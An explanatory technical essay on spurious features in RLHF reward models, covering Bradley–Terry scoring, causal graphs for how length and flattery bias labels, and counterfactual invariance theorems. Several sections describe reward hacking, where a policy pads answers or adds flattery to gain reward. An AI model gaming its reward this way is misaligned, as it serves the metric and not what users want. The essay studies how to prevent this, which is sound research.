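# Counterfactual invariance and causal regularizers for reward models

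## Reward models, spurious features and causal language

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, estimating how much people would like that response. Developers train it on comparisons in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces responses, and training shifts it towards the ones that the reward model scores highly. Hiring people to judge every response would be too expensive, so the outcome of training depends a lot on how closely the score matches what people want.

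A reward model often tracks more than the quality of a response, because chosen responses differ from rejected ones in many respects. They may be more accurate, but they also tend to be longer or to agree more with what the user already believes, and a reward model can lower its training error by picking up on any of these differences. Length and flattery are the standard examples of spurious features, which Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) call shortcuts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*.

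One line of research treats this as a problem of cause and effect. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) developed a causal account for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied causal ideas to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. The hope is that the reward will depend on the content of a response and stay the same when only spurious features change.

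### From comparisons to a score

The usual bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

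where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. The reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one is the margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%.

Training minimizes −log σ(margin), averaged over all pairs. A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.13, while a pair misranked by the same amount has a loss of 2.13, so misranked pairs influence the network's updates most. When annotators disagree over pairs of the same kind, the loss is lowest when σ(margin) for each choice equals the share of annotators who made it.

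The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding any function of the prompt alone, f(x), to every reward leaves it unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy (the language model in training) also stays the same. *ResponseRank* (2025) recounts the classical result behind this, that comparisons determine Bradley–Terry scores only up to an additive constant, and only among items that the comparisons connect. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. A reward of 3.1 on one prompt and 1.4 on another is therefore no evidence that the first response is better, and a training penalty that compares rewards across prompts is affected by these arbitrary constants.

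Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because policy training also depends on the size of the differences in reward.

The reason is in how developers use the score. The simplest use is best-of-n selection: the language model writes n responses and the one with the highest reward wins. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, maximizing the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The optimal policy has a closed form,

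π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A small β makes that growth steep.

### What a 60% preference for length is worth

Suppose every answer comes in a short and a long version with the same content, and annotators who see both choose the long one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest where σ(margin) = 0.6, which gives a margin of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This margin exactly predicts how often annotators choose the long version.

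Optimizing a reward model amplifies the length preference it learned from annotators. Given a short and a long candidate with the same content, best-of-n selection always picks the long one, whereas annotators picked it six times in ten. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the long version against the short one by 1.5^(1/β), which is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a β of 0.04 in its experiments, which makes the factor about 25,000.

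Padding can also make up for worse content. An answer whose content wins 58% of comparisons at equal length has a reward margin of 0.32 over its rival, so the rival scores higher if padding adds 0.41 to its reward. If the network has learned a reward that keeps rising with length, a policy can keep gaining reward by padding answers well beyond the length of any the annotators read.

Singhal and colleagues found much the same thing in practice. On WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements about long answers to open questions, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Reinforcement learning took the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured the improvement within each band. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain remained. On a set of synthetic dialogues it was 27%, and on technical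 questions 53%, so the effect varies a good deal with the data. They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. (The judges were language models with a possible taste for length of their own, as the paper concedes.)

The same bias appears in a reward model newer than those 2023 ones. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on a widely used preference dataset. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plainer and more elaborate styles. The model ranked pairs correctly 87.6% of the time when the correct answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4%, worse than guessing, when the incorrect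 answer had the more elaborate style. The paper also cites a range of 56–63% for how often the longer response wins across open preference datasets. This is close to the invented 60% above, but quality was not held equal in these datasets, and some of the longer responses won because they were better.

Some of the evidence that reward models favor flattery comes from planted features. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, added an agreeable opening phrase to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. A standard reward model trained on this data lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on test pairs where the phrase carried no information. The planted cue was strong. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, that response is the chosen one 16 times out of 17, which corresponds to a margin of ln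 16, or 2.77, nearly seven times the length bonus in the example. The experiment shows that a reward model will learn such a cue when it is in the training data, but it doesn't measure how strong the cue is in ordinary data.

Reward models may not cause all the flattery in finished systems. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three flattery tests on three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on flattery as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned from preferences directly, without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't rule out that reward models increase flattery in other pipelines. But it suggests that a reward that is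 merely neutral about flattery would leave most of it in place.

### Causal vocabulary

The findings above all concern correlations, and the same correlation can arise in quite different ways. Causal inference has a small set of terms for distinguishing them.

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. For length, a simple one has three variables: the content of a response, its length, and its appeal to the annotator. Content affects length, because some things take longer to explain, and it affects appeal. There may or may not be a third arrow, from length to appeal. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

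length = g(content, U₁)

appeal = q(content) + b · length + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything left out, such as the writer's habits and the annotator's mood. The annotator chooses the response with more appeal. If the difference between the two responses' U₂ terms follows a logistic distribution, this is the Bradley–Terry model again, and in the 60% example b times the difference in length is 0.41.

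An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Telling writers to pad every answer to 400 words, whatever its content, replaces the first equation with "length = 400", and the average change in annotators' choices is the effect of that intervention. A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a response that lost at 150 words would have won at 400, with the same content and the same annotator in the same mood. Veitch and colleagues write X(z) for the text as it would have been if the feature Z had taken the value z. Nobody can observe both versions of the same case, and the average can hide what happens in individual cases. If half the annotators like padding and half dislike it equally, the intervention has no average effect even though it changes many verdicts. The formal requirement of counterfactual invariance builds on these single-case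 counterfactuals.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Suppose a dataset pairs responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, and the strong model also writes longer responses. The model that wrote a response therefore affects both its length and its chance of being preferred. Annotators who ignored length would still choose the longer response more often. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a less obvious case, in which the confounder is the user's objective. A person looking for reassurance, for instance, may write prompts that invite flattery and also prefer the flattering reply.

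Selection can create a spurious correlation between length and preference through the choice of which pairs enter the dataset. Suppose annotators are indifferent to length, but a data vendor discards a third of the pairs in which the shorter response won, suspecting that the annotator hadn't read both responses. Out of 100 pairs, 50 wins for the longer response and about 33 for the shorter one remain. The longer response now wins 60% of the remaining pairs, and the fitted margin is again 0.41.

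Collecting more data from the same source won't sort this out. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study what happens with unlimited comparisons. They analyse direct preference optimization, which applies the same logistic loss to the language model itself. Take one content feature c and one spurious feature s. When margins are small, the weight that training puts on the spurious feature is

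θ_s = (2/β) · (σ_cc μ_s − σ_cs μ_c) / (σ_cc σ_ss − σ_cs²),

where each μ is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses in that feature, and each σ is the average product of two such differences. The weight is generally nonzero if chosen responses are longer on average (μ_s), or if differences in length go together with differences in content (σ_cs). The number of comparisons appears nowhere in the formula.

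The qualifier "generally" is needed because the two terms in the numerator can cancel. They cancel when annotators respond only to content and the model's features capture that content in full, since length then adds nothing to the prediction. Any reliance on length that remains with unlimited data therefore comes from pairs in which length still predicts the label after the model has accounted for content. This may happen because annotators reward length, because of selection, or because the features miss part of what made the longer answers good.

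Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as lobby size and building age were only correlated with quality in the training data. Accuracy was 92.25% on test pairs with the same correlations, but fell to 74.00% when the correlations were suppressed and 64.20% when they were reversed. The task is artificial because in real preference data nobody knows for sure which details matter.

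### Who decides what is spurious

The term "spurious feature" tends to blur three questions: whether a feature correlates with the label, whether it affects the label, meaning that changing it would change what annotators choose, and whether the designer wants it rewarded. In the case of the strong and weak models, length correlates with winning but doesn't affect it. If hurried annotators take length as a sign of effort, it does affect the label, but few designers would want to reward it. For a student who needs every step of a proof, the extra length affects the label and the designer probably wants it rewarded.

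Causal analysis can separate features that merely correlate with annotators' choices from features that cause them, but it can't tell us which of those causes the annotators would want to count on reflection. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the example of annotators who fall back on a default, such as a preference for concise answers, when they aren't paying full attention. A consistent default fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and does cause the choices. But the annotators wouldn't want it on reflection, and it reverses their verdict whenever it outweighs the difference they noticed between the two answers. A reward model that correctly learned the causes of the labels would learn the default too.

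Moya and colleagues call a feature spurious "by design" because it should not determine how the policy behaves, and they allow that it may well influence annotators. But they also formally assume that human preferences would not change if the spurious features did. These statements are consistent only if "preferences" means something other than the choices annotators record. Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that does not affect the expected true reward, given the prompt and the other features. This definition is precise, but no dataset contains the true reward, so someone still has to specify it.

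Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide which features are spurious, as a "problem-specific judgement", and for length that seems right. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative. The direction of the bias also changes with the task. On mathematics problems, the baseline reward models that Yang, Yang and colleagues tested gave longer solutions lower scores. Some people want a long answer and others want a single line. A designer who declares length spurious has decided that the reward should not favor either preference on length alone, and no amount of preference data could have settled that decision.

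## How a preference label comes about: rival causal graphs

A designer who has decided that length should earn no reward still has to work out why longer responses tend to win in the data. Annotators may like length, the longer responses may be more complete, or someone may have removed pairs that the shorter response won. A remedy that suits one of these cases can do harm in another. Researchers represent these possibilities as causal graphs, and the published graphs for reward models differ in which variables they include and how the arrows connect them.

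### Length as a bias in the annotator

Wang and colleagues' causal graph has four variables. T is the prompt together with the response, Z is the spurious factor (here length), R is the true reward, and L is the annotator's label. Z influences part of T, T determines R, and R determines L through the Bradley–Terry model. Z also affects L directly, which represents biased labelling. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to this direct effect, because a reward model that predicts L well will also learn the bias.

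Z can stand for a writer's plan or habit of writing at length, since length itself is a property of the text rather than a cause of it. Veitch and colleagues treat negation words such as "not" in the same way, as stand-ins for the writer's intention to use them. The direct arrow from Z to L means that length changes the verdict without making the answer any better. This effect bypasses R but not the text, since an annotator can only find out how long a response is by looking at it. Labels alone can't show whether an effect of length on annotators went through R or bypassed it, so the arrow records the designer's decision that length doesn't count.

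Wang and colleagues then split the text by its causal relations, as Veitch and colleagues do. Some of it doesn't depend on Z at all, such as which facts the answer gets right. Some depends on Z but has no effect on the label. The rest depends on Z and does affect the label, like an extra worked example that annotators enjoy. An invariant reward would use only the part that Z doesn't influence. (The caption to their diagram describes the overlapping part as "influenced by both Z and L", which would mean that the label changes the text. Their definitions elsewhere have the text causing the label, and for comparisons that is the sensible reading.)

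On this graph, the 60% reflects the annotators' taste for length, and taking length's contribution out of the reward is the right repair.

Suppose that annotators don't care about length. They always choose the more complete answer, which is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A graph of this case needs an arrow from content to length, which Wang and colleagues' graph lacks. If a developer forces the reward to be unrelated to length anyway, the reward model loses some information about completeness. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their approach. Their procedure requires the part of the text that Z doesn't influence to also be statistically independent of Z, and when it isn't, the procedure discards more information than necessary.

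Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers balanced the data by length, or split the reward into a length part and a quality part. Both methods weakened the link between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents its own correction but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, since users sometimes explicitly ask for a longer and more detailed answer.

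### Biased labels or a biased model

A reward model can rely on spurious factors even if annotators judge perfectly. In Yang and colleagues' graph, the prompt and response carry both causal and spurious factors, and both kinds of factor have arrows into the *predicted* reward. By definition, the spurious factors have no influence on the true reward. For example, a network might learn to count words because that is easier than recognizing a complete answer. Correcting the labels would not fix this, because they are already correct.

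*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2026) puts a target reward and a learned reward in the same graph. Its method, Crome, trains a reward model on extra answers that a language model has rewritten. The graph starts from a query Q and an answer with two sets of attributes: causal ones, C(A), such as factuality, and spurious ones, SP(A), such as length and formatting. Q determines which causal attributes are relevant, and Q and C(A) together determine the target reward, R\*. SP(A) has two-way links with Q and with C(A), so completeness and length can be correlated, but SP(A) has no arrow into R\*. The learned reward R depends on both sets of attributes, and the aim of training is to make R independent of SP(A) given C(A).

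The diagram labels R\* "Human Labelled or Ground Truth Reward", so one node combines what Wang and colleagues' graph separates into R and L. This is a problem if annotators reward padding, because the human label then differs from the ground truth, and the missing arrow from length can be right only for the ground truth.

Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the path from Q and C(A) to R\* would stay the same if somebody repeated the process with a different labeller or answer generator, while correlations involving spurious attributes might change. This suggests a test for spurious attributes, but the test would miss a bias that all labellers share. Length may well be such a bias. If so, it would look like a cause of quality when judged by stability alone. Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which annotators from different data-collection pipelines tended to pick the longer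 response.

The 2025 version of the paper described Crome as "grounded in" an explicit causal model. In the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues changed this to "inspired by" and called the causal model conceptual, because in practice they ask a language model which attributes are causal. To test the effect of length, they selected 1,105 benchmark pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. An ordinary reward model ranked 65.25% of these pairs correctly, and Crome ranked 83.08% correctly. The gain suggests that Crome relies less on length. It is weaker evidence for the causal graph, because the extra training pairs also taught Crome about accuracy and other qualities, which would help even if annotators did prefer longer responses.

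### The person who asks the question

So far, the annotator has been someone who did not write the prompt. In many chat products, the same person writes the prompt, reads two responses and picks one. Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar add this person to the graph in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The prompt and the two responses determine two rewards, which determine the label. A variable C represents the user's context, meaning their expertise or what they are trying to do. C has arrows into both rewards, and also into the prompt if users write their own.

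Their example is a group of medical experts among ordinary users. Experts ask about niche topics, which draw complex answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do. Suppose half the users are experts, who choose the longer answer 80% of the time, and the rest choose it 40% of the time, so that it wins 60% overall. If only experts ask niche questions, a reward model with no information about who is asking will learn the experts' preference for every niche question. When a layperson then asks one, the model will score the long answer 1.39 higher than the short one, although the layperson's own choices imply a margin of −0.41.

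Removing length from the reward would be a poor fix because it ignores what both groups want. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove the arrow from C to the prompt, so the experts' tastes would no longer be confounded with the topic. The arrows from C to the rewards would remain, so the two groups would still disagree, and the developer would need to know something about who is asking to serve both.

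The connection between user and prompt is sometimes built into the data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another set for harmlessness, so the annotator's objective and the type of prompt coincide completely. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also point out that the effect of a feature can depend on the task. The best level of conciseness differs between a summary and a story, so a single arrow from length to reward may hide effects that run in opposite directions.

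### Which came first, the text or the verdict

In all these graphs, the text causes the label, which is called the causal direction. In the anti-causal direction, the label, or some underlying quality that it reports, comes first and shapes the text. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) gives the rule of thumb that whichever variable exists first is usually the cause, provided that somebody produced the other from it. If a writer states an intention and then writes a message, the intention causes the text. If other people read the message afterwards and label its intention, the text causes the label. These two ways of collecting labels could produce datasets with identical words and labels.

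By this rule, ordinary human comparisons run in the causal direction, and so do labels from a language model that reads two finished responses and picks one. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that GPT-4o generally preferred whichever response came later, while human annotators showed no significant preference for position. Both leaned towards the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but people tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. None of these preferences was strong, but they suggest that a causal graph drawn for human annotators may need different arrows for an AI judge.

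Another kind of AI-written label is anti-causal. A developer can ask a model for a good answer and a careless one, and record the good one as the winner without anyone comparing them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built texts this way for 30 legal tasks in *JudgmentBench*, asking Claude Opus 4.6 for work at three levels of quality. They then had practicing lawyers compare the results, so the texts have both an intended quality, set before they were written, and a human verdict, given afterward. The lawyers' individual comparisons matched the intended order at a rate of 0.669, but the ranking from all the comparisons combined was much closer to it, with an average rank correlation of 0.908.

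The 60% can arise here too, with no annotator involved, if the model writes longer answers when asked for good work. The developer would then want to generate more good answers and more careless ones to balance length within each group. Crome's rewritten answers also fit this case, because the instruction to improve or degrade an attribute determines the winner before the new text is written. Srivastava and colleagues add these pairs to UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, so their reward model trains on data from both causal directions.

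Veitch and colleagues show that the statistical condition to impose on a predictor depends on the causal graph, so getting the causal direction wrong can backfire. They tried both conditions on product reviews, in a task where the type of product had shaped the text. The condition that did not match the graph made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive adjectives for negative ones, when the goal was to make them less sensitive.

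Wang and colleagues' data on flattery don't quite fit their graph. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." mostly to the chosen responses. The labels came first and determined where the phrase went, whereas an arrow from Z to L means that the phrase influenced the annotator. They also train a version that applies its penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, which fits this order better, but they justify it on practical grounds and don't derive it from the graph.

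In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a graph in which the intention behind the prompt and a hidden artifact, such as verbosity, jointly cause the response, and the artifact is independent of both the prompt and the intention. This independence is hard to believe for length, since a request for a full proof brings a long answer and a request for a date brings a short one. They trained a decoder to work backwards from the response to the prompt, and used its error to measure how well the response served the intention. This measure scored the original response above a stylistic rewrite in up to 87.7% of cases, but it did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that their measure adds something human labels lack, but it also means that the measure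 explains very little about how those labels came about.

### Labels that never arrive

Selection happens when the chance that an example enters the dataset depends on both its label and the spurious variable. For example, a data vendor might discard a third of the comparisons that the shorter response won. Reweighting can correct the resulting bias if the discard rule is known.

Voluntary feedback is heavily selected because most users never leave any. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies signals such as copying a response, modeled as copy = preference × action, where each factor is 0 or 1. A copy therefore shows that the user liked the response and acted on it, but the absence of a copy could mean dislike, inaction or both. For example, people often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything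 from a casual chat, even if they enjoyed it.

Suppose users see 100 long answers and 100 short ones and like half of each. They copy 30% of the long answers they like, because those are worth keeping, and 20% of the short ones. That makes 15 long copies and 10 short ones, so 60% of the copied answers are long even though users like both kinds equally. A developer who treats every uncopied answer as a failure will train a reward model that favors length. This method tries to correct the problem by estimating the decision to act separately from the preference.

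The paper's experiments don't test whether real users behave like this. They simulate feedback from three labelled datasets, and the probability that a user acts depends on the true preference, whereas in the motivating example people's likelihood of copying depended on the kind of conversation. Real feedback also comes from people who wrote their own prompts, so a realistic graph needs the user as a common cause as well as selection.

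### What could tell the graphs apart

One way to test the explanations of the 60% is to show annotators the same content at two lengths. The table gives the expected result and the remedy for each explanation. If length plays no role in an explanation, the table assumes that annotators are indifferent to it.

| Source of the 60% | Long version chosen, same content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators like length | 60% | Take length's contribution out of the reward |
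| Complete answers run long | 50% | Teach the model to recognize completeness |
| Experts ask niche questions and like detail | 80% of experts, 40% of others | Record who is asking; randomize prompts to separate user from topic |
| A developer requested good and careless answers | 50% | Balance length within each level of quality |
| A vendor discarded some of the shorter responses' wins | 50% | Restore or reweight the missing pairs |
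| Users copy long answers more readily | 50% | Model the decision to copy separately |

The experiment would detect a preference for longer responses, but it can't distinguish between the explanations that predict 50%. To tell those apart, the developer needs records of how the data was produced: who or what wrote the responses, whether the verdict was decided before the text was written, and which pairs are missing.

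It is also hard to change one feature of a text and nothing else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone by instructing language models to sound either cautious or authoritative, and hid the instruction from the annotators. Because the instruction might change the number of real errors, they also checked a subset of the responses carefully themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response sounded assertive. This is good evidence for an arrow from style to human judgement. But the cautious instruction changed more than tone. It raised the rate of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of their main analysis and relied on their own checks to account for the other differences.

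In the same paper, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't establish a causal arrow between them. Hosking and colleagues say they can't easily tell which way the influence runs. Assertive responses may be better, or good responses may strike people as assertive.

Few of the other arrows have had even this much testing. Wang and colleagues assume the direct arrow from length to the label on the general ground that human labels are often biased. Srivastava and colleagues assume that spurious attributes have no arrow into the target reward, and Lu and colleagues assume that artifacts are unrelated to the prompt. The order of events is easier to establish, since a developer can usually find out whether the label or the text came first.

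Ordinary preference data may not show whether artifacts such as length affect the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, prove that the data can't always distinguish between two graphs that are identical except for an arrow from artifacts to the label. Their proof uses an extreme case in which quality and length always rise by the same amount. A model that puts a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length then predicts exactly the same labels as one that puts 0.5 on each. Real correlations are looser, but real datasets also lack a direct measure of quality, so a developer can't simply hold quality fixed and check whether length still matters.

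Liu and colleagues change the training data without finding out which graph is true. They add pairs that use responses written for other prompts, labeling a response that fits the prompt as better than one that doesn't, and two that don't fit as tied. The off-topic responses are as long as the others, so length doesn't predict the winner in the new pairs. Liu and colleagues claim that training on the combined data leaves no arrow from artifacts to the label. That seems too strong, because the original comparisons stay in the training set, and if annotators favored length there, the new pairs only dilute the preference.

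## What counterfactual invariance requires and what data can show

Counterfactual invariance is a requirement on the reward model, whereas the causal graphs describe how labels come about. A response should get the same score it would have gotten at another length, with everything that length doesn't affect held fixed. Preference data contain each response at only one length, so nobody can check this requirement by comparing the two versions. A few theorems establish what the data can still show.

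### Two versions of the definition

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost surely, for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is again the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z. "Almost surely" allows exceptions only if their total probability is zero. Wang and colleagues write the same condition for rewards as r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)), with T standing for the prompt and response together. The equality has to hold one response at a time. If a 150-word answer scores 1.2, the 400-word answer that would have stood in its place must also score 1.2. For a Z with separate values, such as short and long, Veitch and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring the reward to depend only on the part of the text that Z doesn't influence.

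A weaker form of counterfactual invariance requires only that the rewards of the long versions have the same distribution as the rewards of the short versions. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar condition. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses an exclusive-or to show that the weaker form doesn't imply the stronger one. Suppose Z and U are two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Setting Z to 0 makes Y equal to U, and setting Z to 1 makes Y the opposite of U. Y is 1 half the time in both cases, so its distribution doesn't depend on Z, even though changing Z always changes Y.

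A reward model could satisfy the distributional version of invariance even though changing an answer's length always changes its reward. Suppose half the prompts are how-to questions and half are factual questions, both kinds get long and short answers equally often, and all the answers have equally good content. Annotators who see the same content at two lengths choose the long version 60% of the time for how-to questions and the short version 60% of the time for factual ones. A reward model might then give 0.2 to long how-to answers and short factual answers, and −0.2 to short how-to answers and long factual answers. Long and short answers would have the same distribution of rewards, half 0.2 and half −0.2, but changing the length of any answer would change its reward by 0.4.

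Comparing long and short answers within each type of question would expose this pattern. The more the comparison holds fixed, the stronger the distributional version becomes. Fawkes and Evans prove that it coincides with the strict version once the comparison holds the predictor's whole input fixed. Ordinary data don't allow that comparison, because each text comes at only one length.

### The independence that invariance implies

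An invariant predictor has a statistical property that a developer can check. Veitch and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 states this property for three situations. Y is the label, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "among examples with the same".

1. If the label came first and shaped the text, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
2. If the text came first, and nobody selected examples according to both Y and Z, then f(X) ⊥ Z. A confounder of Y and Z may be present.
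3. If the text came first, selection took place, Y and Z have no confounder, and their association is purely spurious, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

An association is purely spurious if the rest of the text adds no information about the label, given Z and the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. The proof starts from the fact that an invariant predictor uses only the part Z doesn't influence. The causal graph then shows whether that part is independent of Z overall or only among examples with the same label.

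Suppose, for example, that we have 100 long answers and 100 short ones, and half of each group has good content. A predictor gives good content a 1 and bad content a 0, whatever the length. If someone discards half of the good short answers, the average score stays at 0.5 for the long answers but falls to 0.33 for the short ones. The predictor then fails a test of overall independence between score and length, even though it ignores length. It passes the test that compares examples with the same label, because every good answer still scores 1 and every bad one scores 0.

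Suppose instead that nobody discards anything, but annotators approve half of the bad long answers as well as all the good ones. The average score is 0.5 at both lengths, so the predictor passes the overall test. But among approved answers, the average is 1 for short answers and 0.67 for long ones, so the predictor fails the test within labels. A developer who picks the wrong test will penalize a reward model that is already invariant.

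All three parts also assume that nothing else links Z to the part of the text it doesn't influence. An invariant reward that scores complete answers higher will therefore fail the overall test if complete answers tend to be longer.

Fawkes and Evans give a more general result that helps with some of these cases. An invariant predictor is independent of Z given any valid adjustment set, which is a set of variables that, when held fixed, leaves only the causal part of the association between Z and the prediction. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, so the prompt belongs in this set, and the developer should compare long and short answers to the same prompt. This comparison is also unaffected by the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. But if more complete answers to the same prompt also tend to be longer, the developer would have to measure completeness too.

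### Performance on new data

In Theorem 4.2, Veitch and colleagues also consider the benefit of using an invariant predictor on new data that has the same causal graph and label proportions as the training data, but a different selection rule or confounder distribution. Preference data easily meets the condition on labels if the developer shuffles the order of each pair, because "the first response won" is then true half the time in any dataset.

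Under the theorem's conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data also has the lowest average loss of any invariant predictor on the new data. This holds without further conditions if the label came before the text. If the text came first, the association must be purely spurious and must come from selection alone or from confounding alone. If it comes from confounding, the confounder must also shift the expected label by the same amount whatever the content.

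This holds because the best invariant predictor is the expected label given the part of the text that Z doesn't influence. When the label influences the text, it influences this part in the same way in both datasets, so if the label proportions are equal, Bayes' rule gives the same expectation in both. With a confounder, this part might predict the label differently in each dataset, but the constant-shift requirement excludes this.

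In the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of a bias on the chance of winning depends on how far apart the two responses already are. A length bonus of 0.41 raises that chance from 50% to 60% for a response whose content matches its rival's, but only from 88% to 92% for one that was already 2 points ahead. If the share of annotators who prefer longer responses differs between two datasets, the best invariant reward may therefore differ a little too. This means the guarantee doesn't strictly cover biased annotators, the case where reward model designers would most want it.

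The experiments were still encouraging. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether readers found a product review helpful. In only 30% of the training data were positive reviews labeled helpful or negative ones unhelpful. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance on test data where 80% of reviews fit this pattern. Classifiers trained with a penalty that matched the causal graph were less accurate on data like the training set, but their accuracy fell less as the correlation changed.

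Theorem 4.2 compares invariant predictors only with each other. Theorem 4.4 considers all predictors and shows that the best invariant predictor is not minimax in general, so another predictor may have a lower loss on the worst of the possible new datasets. In one of Veitch and colleagues' examples, Z determines the text and the text determines the label. A predictor that uses the text is then always right in every dataset, while an invariant predictor must make the same guess for every text.

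In their other example, the text shows whether Y and Z are both 1. Suppose an answer contains a full derivation only if the writer both understood the problem and wrote at length. A derivation then proves understanding in any dataset, but an invariant predictor has to ignore it, because the same writer would have left it out of a brief answer. If half the writers understand, the invariant predictor gives every answer a 50% chance of coming from a writer who understood, for a loss of 0.69. A predictor that gives 100% when it finds a derivation and 50% otherwise never does worse, and its loss is 0.52 if half the answers are long, independently of understanding.

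The invariant predictor is minimax if the association is purely spurious, the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Any predictor that performs better on one dataset by using the correlation then performs worse on another where the correlation is reversed. But *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that purely spurious features are less common in language tasks than features the label depends on. Length seems to be a mixture of the two, since padding may be purely spurious but the extra steps that complete a proof are not.

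### One dataset, any degree of invariance

Invariance implies independence, but a training penalty needs the reverse, because the developer enforces the independence and hopes to get invariance. Veitch and colleagues say that the independence is necessary but not sufficient, and they attribute this to the limits of observational data. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences puts any lower bound on the probability of invariance, which is the share of cases where changing Z would leave the outcome unchanged.

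The proof needs only two binary variables. Z is an answer's length, long or short, and Y is its score, high or low. Half of the long answers score high, and so do half of the short ones, so score and length are independent. Each answer is one of four types, depending on the scores it would get if it were long and if it were short.

| Type of answer | Score if short | Score if long | Share of answers |
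|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | Low | Low | λ |
| Always high | High | High | λ |
| Better long | Low | High | ½ − λ |
| Better short | High | Low | ½ − λ |

The number λ can be anything from 0 to ½. If length is assigned without regard to type, the long answers that score high are the "always high" and "better long" ones, which make up λ + (½ − λ) = ½ of all long answers. The short answers that score high are the "always high" and "better short" ones, which also make up ½ of all short answers. λ cancels out in both sums, so the same data fit every value of λ and can't determine the probability of invariance, which is the combined share of the top two rows, or 2λ. Length never matters at λ = ½, matters for half the answers at λ = ¼, and matters for all of them at λ = 0, which is the exclusive-or again.

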